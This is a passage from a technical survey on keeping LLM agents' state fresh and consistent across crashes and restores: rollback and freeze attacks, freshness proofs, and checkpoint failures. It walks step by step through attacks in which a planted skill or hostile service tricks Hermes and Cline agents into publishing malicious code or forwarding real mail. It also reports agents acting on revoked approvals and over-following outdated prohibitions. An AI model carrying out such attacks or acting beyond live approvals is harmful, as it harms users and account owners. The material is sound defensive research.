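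Logging the intention first also helps with duplicate agents. A new driver begins by appending an entry that declares it the only valid driver. Suppose this entry gets position 9 and an intention from the old driver gets position 10. Every program that reads the log ignores the intention, so the executor never carries it out. ElephantAgent would reject the old copy's next state but could not stop a tool call that the copy had already made. LogAct does not elect executors this way, so a replacement executor has to cut the old one off from outside services, unless those services tolerate repeated requests.

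In LogAct, an old local snapshot of the driver does no harm if the log is current. The restarted driver loads the snapshot and replays all later log entries. These include the model's replies, so the driver rebuilds the same conversation without querying the model again. The executor can't recover this way because repeating its actions could do damage. It reports the restart in the log, and the model then proposes steps to find out what happened. These steps go through the voters like any other action. LogAct describes an experiment in which an agent was killed after computing checksums for 1,184 of 2,000 folders. A second agent read the first one's intentions, counted the results in the output file and completed the remaining 816.

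The check depends on how the log is stored. Balakrishnan and colleagues assume that the log is durable and always available. They consider crashes and misbehaving executors, but not a storage operator who removes recent entries. Their implementations keep the log in memory, in an SQLite file or in a remote database. An attacker with access to the SQLite file can roll back the agent by replacing the file with an older copy. An intruder on the agent's machine can't reach the remote database, but the database's administrator can still remove entries from it.

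| System | What it records | When | Where the reference is | If someone restores all of the agent's local files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElephantAgent | a digest of the tools and memory | at the end of each query | in a group of TEEs on other machines | the guard refuses the query |
| MemLineage | signed memory entries and their origins | whenever the agent stores a memory | on the agent's own machine | the old memories pass every check |
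| LogAct with a remote log | intentions, votes, results and messages | before and after each action | in a database trusted to keep every entry | the driver catches up from the log |

"Local files" in the last column means different things for the three systems. LogAct's driver can rebuild the conversation, but the log does not contain instruction files that the executor reads from the project. An outdated AGENTS.md could therefore mislead a LogAct agent unless the organisation put the rule about approved reviewers in a policy entry that the voters enforce.

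The designs could also be combined by including the previous entry's hash in each LogAct entry and keeping the newest hash in a Nimble ledger. The database's administrator could then no longer remove recent entries unnoticed. This would require a ledger append before every action, but even Nimble's slower set-up would typically add little to the wait for the model. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that this wait already takes up most of the time in a simple task.

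## How old a proof of freshness may be

ElephantAgent's guard reads the ledger at the start of a query and relies on the answer until the query ends, perhaps hours later. The answer shows only that the state was the latest when the ledger service read its newest entry, and somebody may commit a new state a millisecond afterwards. *RFC 9334*, a reference architecture for remote attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, treats this gap as unavoidable, so a designer can only make it small enough for whoever relies on the proof to accept.

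How much a proof's age matters depends on who else can change the state. If only one running copy of the invoice agent can write to its ledger, an hour-old proof that entry 42 is the newest stays correct until that copy commits entry 43. The proof may be wrong if the operator has started a second copy, or if the owner can record a withdrawn permission in the ledger directly. Age also matters when an outsider relies on the proof. Before carrying out a payment, a bank might want evidence that the agent is following its current instructions, but the agent may have committed ten new versions since it obtained the proof.

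### Nonces, timestamps and epoch identifiers

The IETF describes three ways to date a signed statement. In one, the bank sends a nonce as its challenge at 12:00:00 by its own clock and receives the signed answer at 12:00:02. The signature is then at most two seconds old, whatever the host did in between. If the bank uses the answer at 12:05, the signature is at most five minutes old. Its maximum age is always the time since the challenge, measured only by the challenger's clock. However, every check needs a round trip, and the challenger has to remember its outstanding nonces. Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols*, note that current attestation technology commonly uses nonces.

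A nonce dates the signature but not the information in the signed statement. The agent may have read the ledger at 11:10:00, kept the result, and signed it at 12:00:01 with the bank's new nonce. The IETF's remedy is for the signer to report how long it held the value. Then

age ≤ (time now − time the nonce was sent) + (time of signing − time of reading).

The first difference comes from the bank's clock and the second from the agent's, so the clocks need not agree. Here the limit is 2 seconds plus 50 minutes and 1 second. But the bank has to trust the agent's figure. The bank could avoid this by having the ledger's endorsers sign its nonce, since they look up the newest entry after receiving the nonce.

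A timestamped proof includes the time it was signed and often an expiry time. Any number of recipients can use the same proof without contacting the signer. Let V be the validity period and ε the greatest difference between the signer's clock and the recipient's. The recipient accepts the proof until its own clock reaches the expiry time, so an accepted proof is at most V + ε old. If the proof is valid for 5 minutes and the clocks agree to within 10 seconds, the maximum age is 5 minutes 10 seconds. The IETF advises recipients to make their threshold large enough to allow for clock differences. If the bank raises its threshold to 5 minutes 10 seconds for this reason, it might accept a proof up to 5 minutes 20 seconds old.

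The bank must also repeat the comparison at every payment. Agents keep connections open for a long time, so a proof that was fresh when a connection opened may expire before it closes.

Epoch identifiers need no round trip or synchronised clocks. A distributor, the only party that needs a clock, regularly sends everyone a new identifier, and signers put the newest one they have in each proof. Because identifiers reach some participants later than others, a recipient usually accepts the last few. Suppose the distributor sends one every E seconds, delivery takes at most d seconds, and the recipient accepts the last w identifiers. The recipient stops accepting an identifier when the w-th later one arrives, so an accepted proof is at most wE + d seconds old. With one identifier a minute, two accepted identifiers and a delay of up to 5 seconds, the limit is 125 seconds. A company with a thousand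 agents could date all their proofs by remembering two identifiers instead of a thousand nonces.

The limit holds only while the identifiers arrive on time. If an attacker withholds them from one participant, that participant stays in a past epoch, and usually others reject its proofs or it rejects theirs. Delay is more dangerous, because a bank that receives every identifier an hour late will accept hour-old proofs as current. The IETF recommends authenticating the identifiers and using a channel that reveals missing or reordered ones, but acknowledges that this does not stop an attacker who delays them all.

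### Anchoring only some of the updates

An agent may anchor only every k-th update, to use a hardware counter less often or avoid round trips. After a restart, the program has to accept the anchored state and any later state that properly continues from it, because an ordinary crash could have left any of these as the newest state. An attacker can therefore drop up to k − 1 updates unnoticed.

Suppose the invoice agent updates its state every 20 seconds and anchors every 15 updates. It anchors update 15 after 300 seconds and is due to anchor update 30 after 600. If the attacker crashes the agent at 580 seconds, just after update 29, and restores update 15, the agent loses 14 updates, or 280 seconds of history. If update 16 withdrew the payment rule, the rule is in force again. But anchoring less often makes the counter last much longer. A TPM counter that tolerates 300,000 increments would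 last about ten weeks with an increment at every update, and nearly three years with one every 15 updates.

The figure of 280 seconds holds only if the agent keeps working. If it goes idle after update 29, the same 14 updates can stay exposed all night. The agent could prevent this with a timer, for example by anchoring after 15 updates or five minutes, whichever comes first. The attacker may also collect several continuations through repeated crashes, as with a simple counter, unless the agent anchors again at every restart. It would also make sense to immediately anchor any update that withdraws a permission or records a payment, and to batch only the rest.

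*Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposes batching for eLSM, a database that runs in an SGX enclave but stores most of its data outside. New records go into a memory buffer in the enclave and a log file on disk. The database later merges them into larger sorted files arranged in several levels, and the enclave keeps a digest of each level. If the host returns an old record, the accompanying proof must either include the newer record with the same key or show that no more recent level contains one. The enclave therefore detects old records immediately while it is running.

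After a restart, however, the host can supply an older copy of the whole database. To detect this, eLSM would periodically write a hash of all the data to a trusted counter. The hash takes little computation to maintain, because the digests of the large levels change only when the database merges files, and each new record only extends a hash chain over the log. To reduce the overhead further, Tang and colleagues suggest a write buffer in front of the counter, with a size that the administrator can set. A larger buffer means fewer counter updates, but it also lets a rollback remove more of the recent writes. They do not recommend a size and did not measure the effect.

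Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage also works in batches, recording the root of its memory log at start-up and after every N entries. If a designer moved these roots to a remote ledger, an attacker could still remove up to N − 1 of the newest entries.

### Withholding a new version

An attacker can also keep an agent out of date without replaying anything older than what it already has. Suppose head office publishes the invoice agent's payment policy on a server. The agent downloads it every hour and rejects any version lower than the highest it has seen, which is 41. Head office then publishes version 42, which withdraws the payment rule, but an attacker on the network keeps sending the agent version 41. The signature is genuine and the version number is not lower than 41, so the agent accepts the policy and continues under the old rule.

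The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for secure software updates, calls this an indefinite freeze attack. Remembering the highest version stops a rollback but not a freeze. TUF's *Security* page gives the principle behind its defense, which is that trust should expire unless somebody renews it.

The Update Framework (TUF) applies this principle to metadata, the small signed files that describe a release. An automated process regularly signs a new timestamp file, even when there is no new release. This file contains the hash of a snapshot file, which lists the current version numbers of the other metadata. An attacker can replay the last timestamp file only until it expires. After that, the client can detect that it may be missing updates, although it still can't get them. TUF leaves the next step to the application.

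FINOS's *Tool release metadata v1*, a scheme for publishing software tools with TUF, sets these limits:

| File | Contents | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | hash of the current snapshot file | 24 hours |
| Snapshot | current version numbers of the targets metadata | 7 days |
| Targets | hashes and sizes of the released files | 30 days |
| Root | keys for the other files | 366 days |

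An attacker who replays a newly signed timestamp file could hide a new release for about 24 hours. The client reads the time once, at the start of a refresh, and uses it for every expiry check. This keeps the checks consistent, but if an attacker slows the download, a file may expire before the refresh ends.

The timestamp key must be online to sign automatically, which makes it easier to steal than an offline key. A thief could keep signing the old snapshot as current, but only until the snapshot expires, after at most 7 days. The thief could not use this key to approve a malicious file.

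An expired timestamp file can still set a lower limit on the version number a client will accept. VMware describes a test in which a client refreshes after its first timestamp file has expired and must still use that file's version number to detect a rollback. Otherwise, an attacker could wait for the file to expire and then offer an older version. The lower limit also creates a risk, known in TUF as a fast-forward attack. If an attacker can raise the version number far above its true value, the client rejects later genuine releases as rollbacks.

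*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls these regular signatures, or heartbeats, by far the most controversial part of TUF, because they address a fairly narrow threat. They also make every client dependent on the signing process. If it stops for longer than the timestamp's lifetime, clients can't tell the failure from an attack. The threat seems less narrow for an agent that gets its permissions from a published file, because withholding one update keeps a withdrawn permission in force. A nonce would expose the withheld update at the next check, but the signer would have to answer every agent individually, whereas any untrusted server can distribute an expiring file.

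### Transparency logs and witnesses

A transparency log is a public ledger that outsiders can check for entries that should not be there. Certificate Transparency applies this idea to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Tang and colleagues describe how log servers collect new certificates, auditors alongside the browser ask for proof that a certificate is in the log, and monitors look for certificates wrongly issued for their own domain.

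In the original design, the log server first returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a fixed time called the maximum merge delay, commonly 24 hours. Browsers accept this promise, so a website can use a certificate for up to a day before monitors can find it. The log must also sign its current root at least once per merge delay, even if it has received nothing new. A root signed at time T need only cover certificates received before T − 24 hours, so a client that accepts day-old roots may miss entries submitted in the last 48 hours.

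This kind of promise is too weak to anchor an agent's state. If the agent treated version 42 as committed when it received the promise and then restarted a minute later, the log's newest root might still cover only version 41. The agent would have to wait for a signed root that includes version 42 before treating it as committed. Some newer logs avoid the problem by adding a certificate to the log before they reply.

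A dishonest log operator can also show different histories to different clients, much as the operator of a forked agent can. Witnesses are independent servers that make this harder. Each witness stores the last root it saw and requires proof that any new root extends the same history before countersigning the new root and the time. A client might require countersignatures no more than ten minutes old from three of five witnesses. An attacker on the network could then keep the client on an outdated root for at most about ten minutes.

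A witness's timestamp shows only that the root was the newest the witness had seen, and the log operator may have a newer one. An operator who withholds an entry from everyone can keep asking the witnesses to countersign the old root with the current time. Witnesses therefore protect clients against inconsistent histories and against an attacker between the client and the log, but not against an operator who stops publishing.

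Tang and colleagues suggest running the log server in an enclave instead, which would remove the need for several logs and for clients to compare what they have seen. The guarantee would then depend on the enclave hardware and on the counter that protects it across restarts.

### Getting the time into a TEE

A timestamp shows how old a proof is only if the clock it is checked against is correct. The IETF observes that in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area, so the program inside cannot trust it. A host that turns this clock back can make an expired proof appear valid.

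Intel TDX gives the protected virtual machine a tick counter that the host cannot turn back, and AMD SEV-SNP offers one as an option. The counter measures elapsed time but not the date, so the program has to get the date from a time server. The program sends a nonce, and the server signs it together with the current time. This works like the IETF's combined method, in which a nonce exchange establishes the difference between two clocks and later messages use timestamps.

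The host carries the program's request for the time and the server's reply, and can delay either one. Suppose the reply contains the time 12:00:00 and arrives 0.2 seconds after the program sent its request. The correct time on arrival is between 12:00:00 and 12:00:00.2. If the host holds the reply for three minutes, the correct time could be anything up to 12:03:00. A program that set its clock to 12:00:00 would accept a proof that expired at 12:01. It should assume the latest possible time, which is the server's time plus the whole wait. A delay can then only make the program treat proofs as expired too early. Without a trustworthy tick counter, the program can't measure the wait, so it has no upper limit on the correct time.

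A proof can expire after the program checks it, even if the clock is correct. For example, the host may suspend the virtual machine for a day between the check and the payment. The bank can catch this by checking the proof's expiry when the payment arrives. Restoring a full memory snapshot creates a similar problem, because the restored program still has the old time in memory and must ask the server for the time again.

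Jin and colleagues' verification algorithm for ElephantAgent checks the nonce in the ledger's answer but not how long the answer took. If a second copy of the agent is running, the host could hold back the ledger's answer to the first copy until the second has committed. The first copy would then begin its query from an outdated state, although the ledger would reject its commit at the end. A deadline for the answer, measured with the tick counter, would limit this delay.

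### When the agent cannot reach its anchor

An agent that loses its connection can't get a new proof, so it can stop, continue on a lease, or continue with fewer permissions. Jin and colleagues chose the first option and describe this preference for safety over availability as standard in state-continuity systems.

Suppose a lease lasts ten minutes and the agent renews it every minute. When the connection fails, the lease still has nine to ten minutes left. The table compares the three choices for the invoice agent, assuming that with reduced permissions it may read invoices and draft payments but not send payments.

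| Choice | Lost in a 5-minute outage | Lost in an 8-hour outage | How long a withdrawn permission may remain usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 5 minutes of all work | 8 hours of all work | until the current query ends |
| Ten-minute lease | nothing | about 7 hours 50 minutes of all work | ten minutes plus clock error |
| Reduced permissions | 5 minutes of payments | 8 hours of payments | throughout the outage, but only for reading and drafting |

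Leases suit short outages, which are probably the most common. The agent should count the ten minutes from when it sent the renewal request, since the host may have delayed the reply. An owner who withdraws a permission during an outage must assume that the agent can use it until the lease expires. If the lease also prevents duplicate copies, a replacement for a crashed agent must wait until the lease expires before it starts.

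An agent running on a lease can't anchor its new states. If it updates every 20 seconds, an attacker could remove up to 30 updates during a ten-minute lease by crashing the machine and restoring the last anchored state. A shorter lease reduces this number, but more outages will stop the agent.

Reduced permissions let some work continue indefinitely, but the owner has to choose them carefully. Drafting a payment under an outdated rule does little harm, since somebody can correct the draft later. Sending a confidential patch to an outside reviewer who has lost approval can't be undone, though it may look equally routine. The invoice agent could sensibly use full permissions until the lease expires and then only read and draft.

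The list of reduced permissions must not be part of the state that an attacker can roll back, or an old copy could restore a list that allows more. The owner could put the list in the attested program or have the services the agent uses enforce it. For example, a bank that rejects any payment without a recent proof blocks payments from a disconnected agent, whatever the agent's files contain.

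## When the newest checkpoint no longer fits the world

A freshness check doesn't compare an agent's state with the outside world, such as a mail service's settings or a company's current staff list. An agent can therefore restore its newest checkpoint, pass the check, and act on a conclusion that is no longer true. For this reason, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, want systems to decide explicitly whether a saved state is a suitable place to resume, and not to continue automatically if it isn't.

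### A mixture of old and new

Wu and colleagues model an agent as a set of components that change independently, such as the conversation, the project files and the programs its tools run. A checkpoint covers a set K of these components, which is its recovery boundary. Suppose the system makes a checkpoint at time t₁ and restores it at a later time t₂. The resumed agent then works with

(sᵢ for each i in K, ρⱼ for each j outside K, W(t₂)),

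where sᵢ is the saved state of component i, ρⱼ is whatever state component j has after the restart, and W(t₂) is the outside world at the time of the restore. The restore does not change the outside world, even if K contains every component of the agent.

The parts of a restored agent's state may never have existed together. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a further requirement, execution continuity. The security-relevant states, decisions, assumptions and effects that an agent carries across a restore must fit a single valid history that an uninterrupted run could have produced. A restore can violate this by combining states that could not occur together, such as a record of a passed security check and files that were never checked. It can also restore an acceptable state but then allow a step that no uninterrupted run would, such as using a one-time approval twice.

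The attacker in this model cannot change or replace checkpoints. They supply instructions, a tool or a service that the agent uses, and may cause a failure that leads someone to restore a checkpoint. An ordinary crash can have the same effect without an attacker.

### How a faithful restore goes wrong

A checkpoint may leave out state the agent needs. Suppose an agent validates a deployment manifest, a file that lists what to install, and the framework saves the note "validated". The manifest is in temporary storage outside the checkpoint. After a crash, the system rebuilds that storage from its original template, and the agent, relying on the restored note, deploys a manifest that was never validated.

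A component outside the checkpoint can also be too new. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) cites a case in which an application cancels part of a conversation but keeps the model's cache, the stored results of processing the earlier text. The cancelled part is no longer in the transcript, but it still influences the model.

Missing state can also stop an agent from doing authorised work. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested how CrewAI 1.15.37 resumes a paused workflow with parallel branches. It kept the user's approval but lost the record that the approved step was still due, so it skipped 336 of 672 approved actions. It correctly withheld all 672 rejected actions. After the researchers fixed the bookkeeping, it completed every approved action.

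In other cases the checkpoint contains all the components, but from different moments. Suppose an agent patches a vulnerable file, tests it and records that the tests passed. If a restore brings back the conversation from after the tests but the files from before the patch, the agent may submit the vulnerable file. Wu and colleagues use a standard consistency condition from distributed computing. If the saved states reflect an event, they must also reflect any event in another saved component that it depended on. The example violates this condition because the test result depended on the patch, which the restored files don't contain. Cline users can create such a mismatch on purpose by restoring only the conversation or only the files.

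The outside world may also have changed since the checkpoint. Let Γ(s, W) be 1 if the judgements and assumptions in the state s are valid in the world W, and 0 otherwise. This failure occurs when

Γ(s, W(t₁)) = 1 but Γ(s, W(t₂)) = 0.

Suppose an agent saves a list of current employees who may receive sensitive documents. One of them then leaves the company, and the restored agent sends that person the next document. The saved state s has not changed, so its digest and version number still match the anchor. But Γ also depends on W, which the anchor does not cover. Γ is a definition rather than a procedure, because computing it requires knowing which outside facts the state relies on. Wu and colleagues found no general mechanism for rechecking all such facts in any of the systems they reviewed.

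An agent may make different choices when it repeats the steps after the checkpoint. Suppose a release agent runs a random selection of regression tests and one fails, but the agent crashes before saving the result. After the restore, it draws a selection without the failing test and releases the build. An attacker who can keep triggering restores can repeat the draw until the build passes. An approval can also remain usable after the agent switches to a different plan. Wu and colleagues found that small differences in the model's output mattered most when the saved state left the next step open, for instance by omitting the order of the steps or the exact condition for success.

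They also describe a fifth failure, the unrecorded external effect. For example, a payment might go through just before a crash, and the restored agent might then repeat it.

### Two attacks that leave the checkpoints alone

In an attack on Hermes, a user asks the agent to remove malicious code from a repository, check the result and prepare a release. The agent follows a skill (a file of instructions for a type of task) that the attacker wrote.

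1. Before the agent edits the files, Hermes saves a checkpoint, which contains the malicious version.
2. The agent removes the malicious code and runs a trusted security check. The cleaned files pass, and the agent keeps this result outside the file checkpoint.
3. The skill directs the agent to a release file that doesn't exist, so the release fails. The skill then recommends a rollback to the checkpoint from before the edit.
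4. The user follows this advice. The malicious files return, but the agent still has the passed check.
5. The agent continues the release without another check and publishes the malicious version.

A recent detector for malicious skills did not flag this one. The skill's warning that repairing the files by hand could leave them at different stages sounds sensible. The attack works only if the user has turned on Hermes's checkpoints, which are off by default, and the result of the passed check survives the restore. Hermes also undoes the last turn of the conversation, but a result from an earlier turn would survive.

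The attack on Cline uses a mail service that applies each command to whichever mailbox is active. The agent is migrating mail settings and has permission to create a forwarding rule only in a test mailbox. The attacker runs a separate compatibility-checking service that can't change any mailbox.

1. The agent selects the test mailbox, prepares the rule and writes the configuration to a file. Cline saves a checkpoint in which the rule is still pending.
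2. The agent creates the rule in the test mailbox, as authorised.
3. It selects the real mailbox for a read-only check, which makes that mailbox active.
4. The attacker's service returns an error, and the user restores the conversation, but not the files, from the checkpoint.
5. The agent sees a pending rule for the test mailbox and sends the command again. The mail service applies it to the real mailbox and starts forwarding real mail.

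Wu and colleagues built the mail service for this test, and the attack depends on how the service defines an active mailbox. A freshness check would not stop either attack, because the user orders both rollbacks.

### How often restores break something

Wu and colleagues then measured all five failures. They took 241 command-line tasks from TerminalBench and 106 tasks from AgentBench, which involve system commands, databases and a simulated household. Each of the 347 tasks ran on five systems with DeepSeek-v4 as the model, for a total of 1,735 runs. After each run, the researchers restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and repeated the steps that followed it. They used a group of AI agents to trace which states depended on which.

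The table gives the share of executions in which each failure occurred. The figures for individual systems are calculated from the published counts.

| System | Checkpoint covers | Missing state | Inconsistent state | Changed outside state | Different choices | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | framework's record | 86.5% | 0% | 28.5% | 65.7% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | framework's record | 94.5% | 0% | 0% | 79.5% | 2.0% |
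| Hermes | project files | 73.2% | 69.2% | 12.7% | 63.4% | 3.2% |
| Cline | project files | 81.8% | 71.8% | 0% | 79.3% | 1.2% |
| E2B | whole sandbox | 0% | 0% | 15.9% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| All | | 67.2% | 28.2% | 11.4% | 67.7% | 2.3% |

LangGraph and CrewAI save their own records consistently but leave out the project files. Hermes and Cline restore files to one point and the conversation to another. E2B captures files and memory at the same instant, which eliminated missing and inconsistent state in these tests. But a snapshot of the whole machine can't stop the outside world from changing or ensure that the model makes the same choices again.

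The systems save checkpoints at different times, so Wu and colleagues advise against using the figures to rank the systems' security. CrewAI's zero for changed outside state is particularly hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues attribute it to CrewAI saving a checkpoint when a task starts, but when describing the experiment they say it saves one when a task ends.

The overall percentages are high partly because "security-relevant" is defined broadly, as any state or output whose change could make the task fail or alter its outcome. A restore that only breaks a build could therefore count. The percentages are better read as how often a restore disturbs something the task depends on than as how often an attacker could benefit. The researchers inspected every case by hand and report that 98.7% of the findings were correct, but they judged them by the same definition. Their error rate for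 missing state implies about 40 false findings, which would reduce the missing-state figure from 67% to about 65%.

Restoring a random checkpoint after a completed run also differs from crash recovery, where people usually restore the newest checkpoint and less has had time to change. The figures are therefore probably too high for ordinary recovery. But few of the tasks involved outside services, so changed outside state and unrecorded effects may well be more common among agents that send mail or make payments.

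Wu and colleagues sampled 30 of the findings and built an attack on each with a malicious skill. All 30 attacks worked. If the sample was random, probably at least 88% of the findings can be exploited this way (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). But an attacker who can write the agent's instructions is already in a strong position and may not need a rollback. The study is a preprint, like most of the 2026 work on agent recovery that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews.

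### A current memory with an outdated plan

An agent's memory can hold up-to-date facts alongside a plan based on older ones. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans a shipment from version 3 of a customer's requirement. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. Another agent retrieves the newest requirement and the newest plan, and ships the order anyway. The latest checkpoint of that memory could contain both records.

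For each input x, let F(x) be the version the plan was based on, C(x) the version the agent now has, and H(x) the version the owner of x now has. The agent's memory is observation-current if C(x) = H(x) for every input that matters to the action. The plan is derivation-current if F(x) = H(x) for every such input. In the shipping example, C and H are both 4 but F is 3, so the memory is current but the plan is not. The reverse can happen when an agent with an old copy of the requirement inherits a plan that a colleague made from the new one.

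Their system, PlanFence, requires the application to store with each plan the exact IDs of the records the planner received. It also requires the application to declare which inputs matter to each protected action. Before such an action:

1. PlanFence follows the links back from the plan, through intermediate records such as a review, until it reaches a declared input on each branch.
2. If an input is missing or appears in two versions, it blocks the action.
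3. Otherwise it asks each input's owner for the current version and permits the action only if F = C = H.
4. If they differ, it fetches any newer content and requests a new plan. If the new plan also fails the check, it blocks the action.

The researchers first ran 30 workflows without any check. 28 of the plans were based on an outdated requirement, but only 3 of the agents that carried them out had an outdated requirement themselves. In 15 runs, the agent had the new requirement but still took the wrong action from the old plan. In 10 others, it noticed the mismatch and acted correctly. The researchers chose this measure after looking at the results, so it shows that the problem occurs but is weak evidence of how common it is.

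They then ran 30 workflows in which the requirement always changed after planning. PlanFence completed all 30 correctly. A system that only refreshed the agent's memory failed every time, but this is weak evidence against refreshing, because the refresh came after the agent had chosen its action. In a later test the agent received the new requirement before choosing, and it chose correctly in 28 of 30 runs. Still, none of these runs ended correctly, because a second agent was working from old data and issued a wrong correction.

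Another experiment isolates the cause better. It used S-Bus, an existing validator that compares the versions an agent has read with the current ones. When one agent inherited another's plan, S-Bus detected none of the 30 outdated plans, because the new agent had read only the new requirement. Once the application also supplied the versions the plan was based on, S-Bus detected all 30.

Over emulated mobile connections, PlanFence delayed each action by 143 to 237 milliseconds, however often the inputs changed. Announcing every change to every agent usually added less delay when inputs changed no more than about once per action. PlanFence can't detect changes to inputs that the application didn't declare. It can also block an agent indefinitely if the inputs keep changing. When inputs changed twice a second and making a new plan took two seconds, it blocked all 30 attempts.

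### Old constraints that look settled

Links to sources are useful only if something uses them to check the sources, and an agent with thousands of memories can't recheck each one. Ding and colleagues note that a months-old summary can override new evidence because it matches a search more strongly. Some 2026 work focuses on detecting outdated memories. The *STALE* benchmark (2026) tests whether a model recognises that a new observation invalidates an older memory, even if the observation doesn't mention that memory. *PACMI* (2026) traces a change in a source to the memories that depend on it and keeps the outdated ones as history.

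*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studies which memories an agent checks when it can't check them all. The agent inherits six one-line memories, each with a link to its source, and may look up the sources of two. One memory reports that a targeted discount lost customers and prohibits using it again. A later record withdrew the prohibition, and the agent sees that record too if it looks up the memory's source. A competitor then cuts its prices, which makes the discount attractive.

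When their memory contained a prohibition, six models looked up its source in about one run in five. When Nakayashiki removed the prohibition from the same memory, they looked up the source in 67% to 73% of runs. When the prohibition was present but out of date, 77.3% of decisions followed the old memory. The figure was 74.7% both in a repetition with new wording and in a scenario about choosing a supplier. In the first two of these experiments, the models followed the current record in all 69 runs where they happened to look up the right source, and in 3 of the 231 runs where they didn't.

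Nakayashiki then replaced one of the two look-ups with a look-up of the critical memory. The share of decisions that followed the current record rose by 74.0, 72.7 and 61.3 percentage points in the three experiments, and by 62.0 points in a test with ten other models. A real agent doesn't know which memory is critical, so these figures show only how much an agent could gain by choosing its look-ups better.

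Instructing the models to prefer memories that contain a limit or prohibition on one of the options achieved a similar gain, raising the number of correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150. Adding the date of the latest source record to each memory had no clear effect, with an estimated decrease of 4 points and an interval from an 11.3-point decrease to a 3.3-point increase. Raising the budget from two look-ups to four increased the share of runs in which the models checked the prohibition from 17.0% to 88.7%.

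The instruction worked, but the setting favored it because the outdated memory prohibited the most tempting option. The scenarios were small and scripted, and they don't show how often constraints become outdated in practice. Agents that followed the old prohibition were too cautious, whereas the invoice agent's outdated payment rule makes it too permissive. The experiment doesn't show whether models check old permissions as rarely as old prohibitions.

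### Checking again on restore

Wu and colleagues recommend that saved states contain concrete references. In the executions they studied, they counted 1,357 expressions whose meaning depends on outside circumstances, including "now" 222 times and "current state" 178 times. If an agent saves "the invoice is valid now" on Monday and resumes on Thursday, "now" refers to Thursday, and nobody has checked whether the invoice is still valid. The agent should save which version of which object it judged, and when.

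| Saved judgement | What to save with it | What to check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| The repository passed the security check | digest of the checked files | whether the present files have the same digest |
| The user approved a forwarding rule | the mailbox's permanent ID and the exact rule | whether the command applies to that mailbox |
| These people may receive the document | version and time of the staff list | whether the list has changed |
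| This plan meets the requirement | version of the requirement used | the version its owner has now |

The first of these comparisons would have stopped the attack on Hermes, because the malicious files have a different digest from the cleaned ones. In the Cline attack, putting the mailbox's ID in the command would have been enough, if the mail service accepts an ID. Ordinary program code should make the comparisons and refuse to continue if one fails, since models often don't make them unprompted. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports a test of five models. All five mostly went ahead with unauthorised actions if nobody told them that an approval or another relevant fact had changed, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change.

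An approval also has to stay attached to one exact action. *From Approval to Execution* (2026) describes software that reloads a saved action and reconstructs a different one, with the same tool and approval ID but affecting another file or resource. Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published flaws, since repaired, in three agent products. In 12 of them the software carried out an action that the approval did not cover, and in 5 it still accepted the approval after the facts behind it had changed, such as when a script was rewritten. LangChain and the OpenHands developer kit also run approved calls without rereading the approval.

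Checking facts when the agent's state is restored is useful but may be too early, because they can change again before the agent acts. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, show that agents have this problem even without a restore. In their tests on 66 tasks, combining rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tool calls reduced the vulnerability rate only from 12% to 8%. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes a controller that rejects a recovery plan if resources or permissions have changed since the plan was validated, and rechecks each step just before carrying it out.

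Santos-Grueiro moves the decisive check to the service that carries out the action. The service acts only if a live approval covers exactly this action, the facts behind it are at their current versions, any earlier steps are complete, the request is identical to the approved one, and nobody has cancelled the line of work. All five conditions must hold for the same approval. Suppose approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket and is still live. The ticket changes to version 8, and its owner gives approval 4 for that version and then revokes it. A system that checks each condition separately could combine the live approval 3 with the current version from approval 4, although no live approval covers version 8.

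In a test with OpenHands coding agents, a service that checked only the version of the resource carried out all 12 production changes whose approval had been revoked. A service with the full check carried out none. In 11 of 12 cases where nobody had warned the agent, the agent then published to a test environment for which it had separate permission. The full check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds, but it depends on a complete list of relevant facts. If the invoice agent's approval doesn't mention the supplier's bank account, and the account changes while the agent is stopped, the bank can confirm that the approval is live and send the money to the new account.

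## Repeated actions and reused credentials after a restore

When an agent pays an invoice, the bank and the agent each have a record of the payment. Restoring a checkpoint from before the payment, even if it is the newest one, removes only the agent's record, so the agent sees an approved invoice waiting for payment. Wu and colleagues describe this unrecorded external effect, which can happen just as easily with a sent message or a deletion on another company's server.

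A restored agent may repeat an action that its saved state doesn't record, or lose track of the action's results. Suppose it requests a cloud credential to replace an old one, then crashes before saving the new credential's ID. After the restore, it requests another and saves that one's ID. The credential from the first request stays valid, and nobody knows to revoke it.

### How a $500 transfer becomes $1,000

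In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob, who also runs a service that confirms receipts.

1. The framework saves a checkpoint before the transfer.
2. The agent generates a random reference number and sends the transfer. The bank stores the number and pays Bob $500.
3. The agent asks Bob's service for a receipt. The service returns a malformed reply, which crashes the agent.
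4. The framework restores the checkpoint, in which the transfer has not happened yet.
5. The agent generates a new reference number and sends the transfer again. The bank looks for earlier transfers with this number, finds none, and pays another $500.

The bank recognises a retry only by its reference number, so it treats this as a new transfer. Bob can crash the agent again to get another $500, and each payment will look legitimate in the bank's records.

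The language model is only part of the reason for the double payment. Zheng and colleagues blame it because it may write a different request each time, even with its randomness turned off, but an ordinary program that draws a new random number for each attempt would also pay twice unless it saved the number before first using it. However, a model may also reword the payment's description, so even a bank that compared whole requests could miss the retry.

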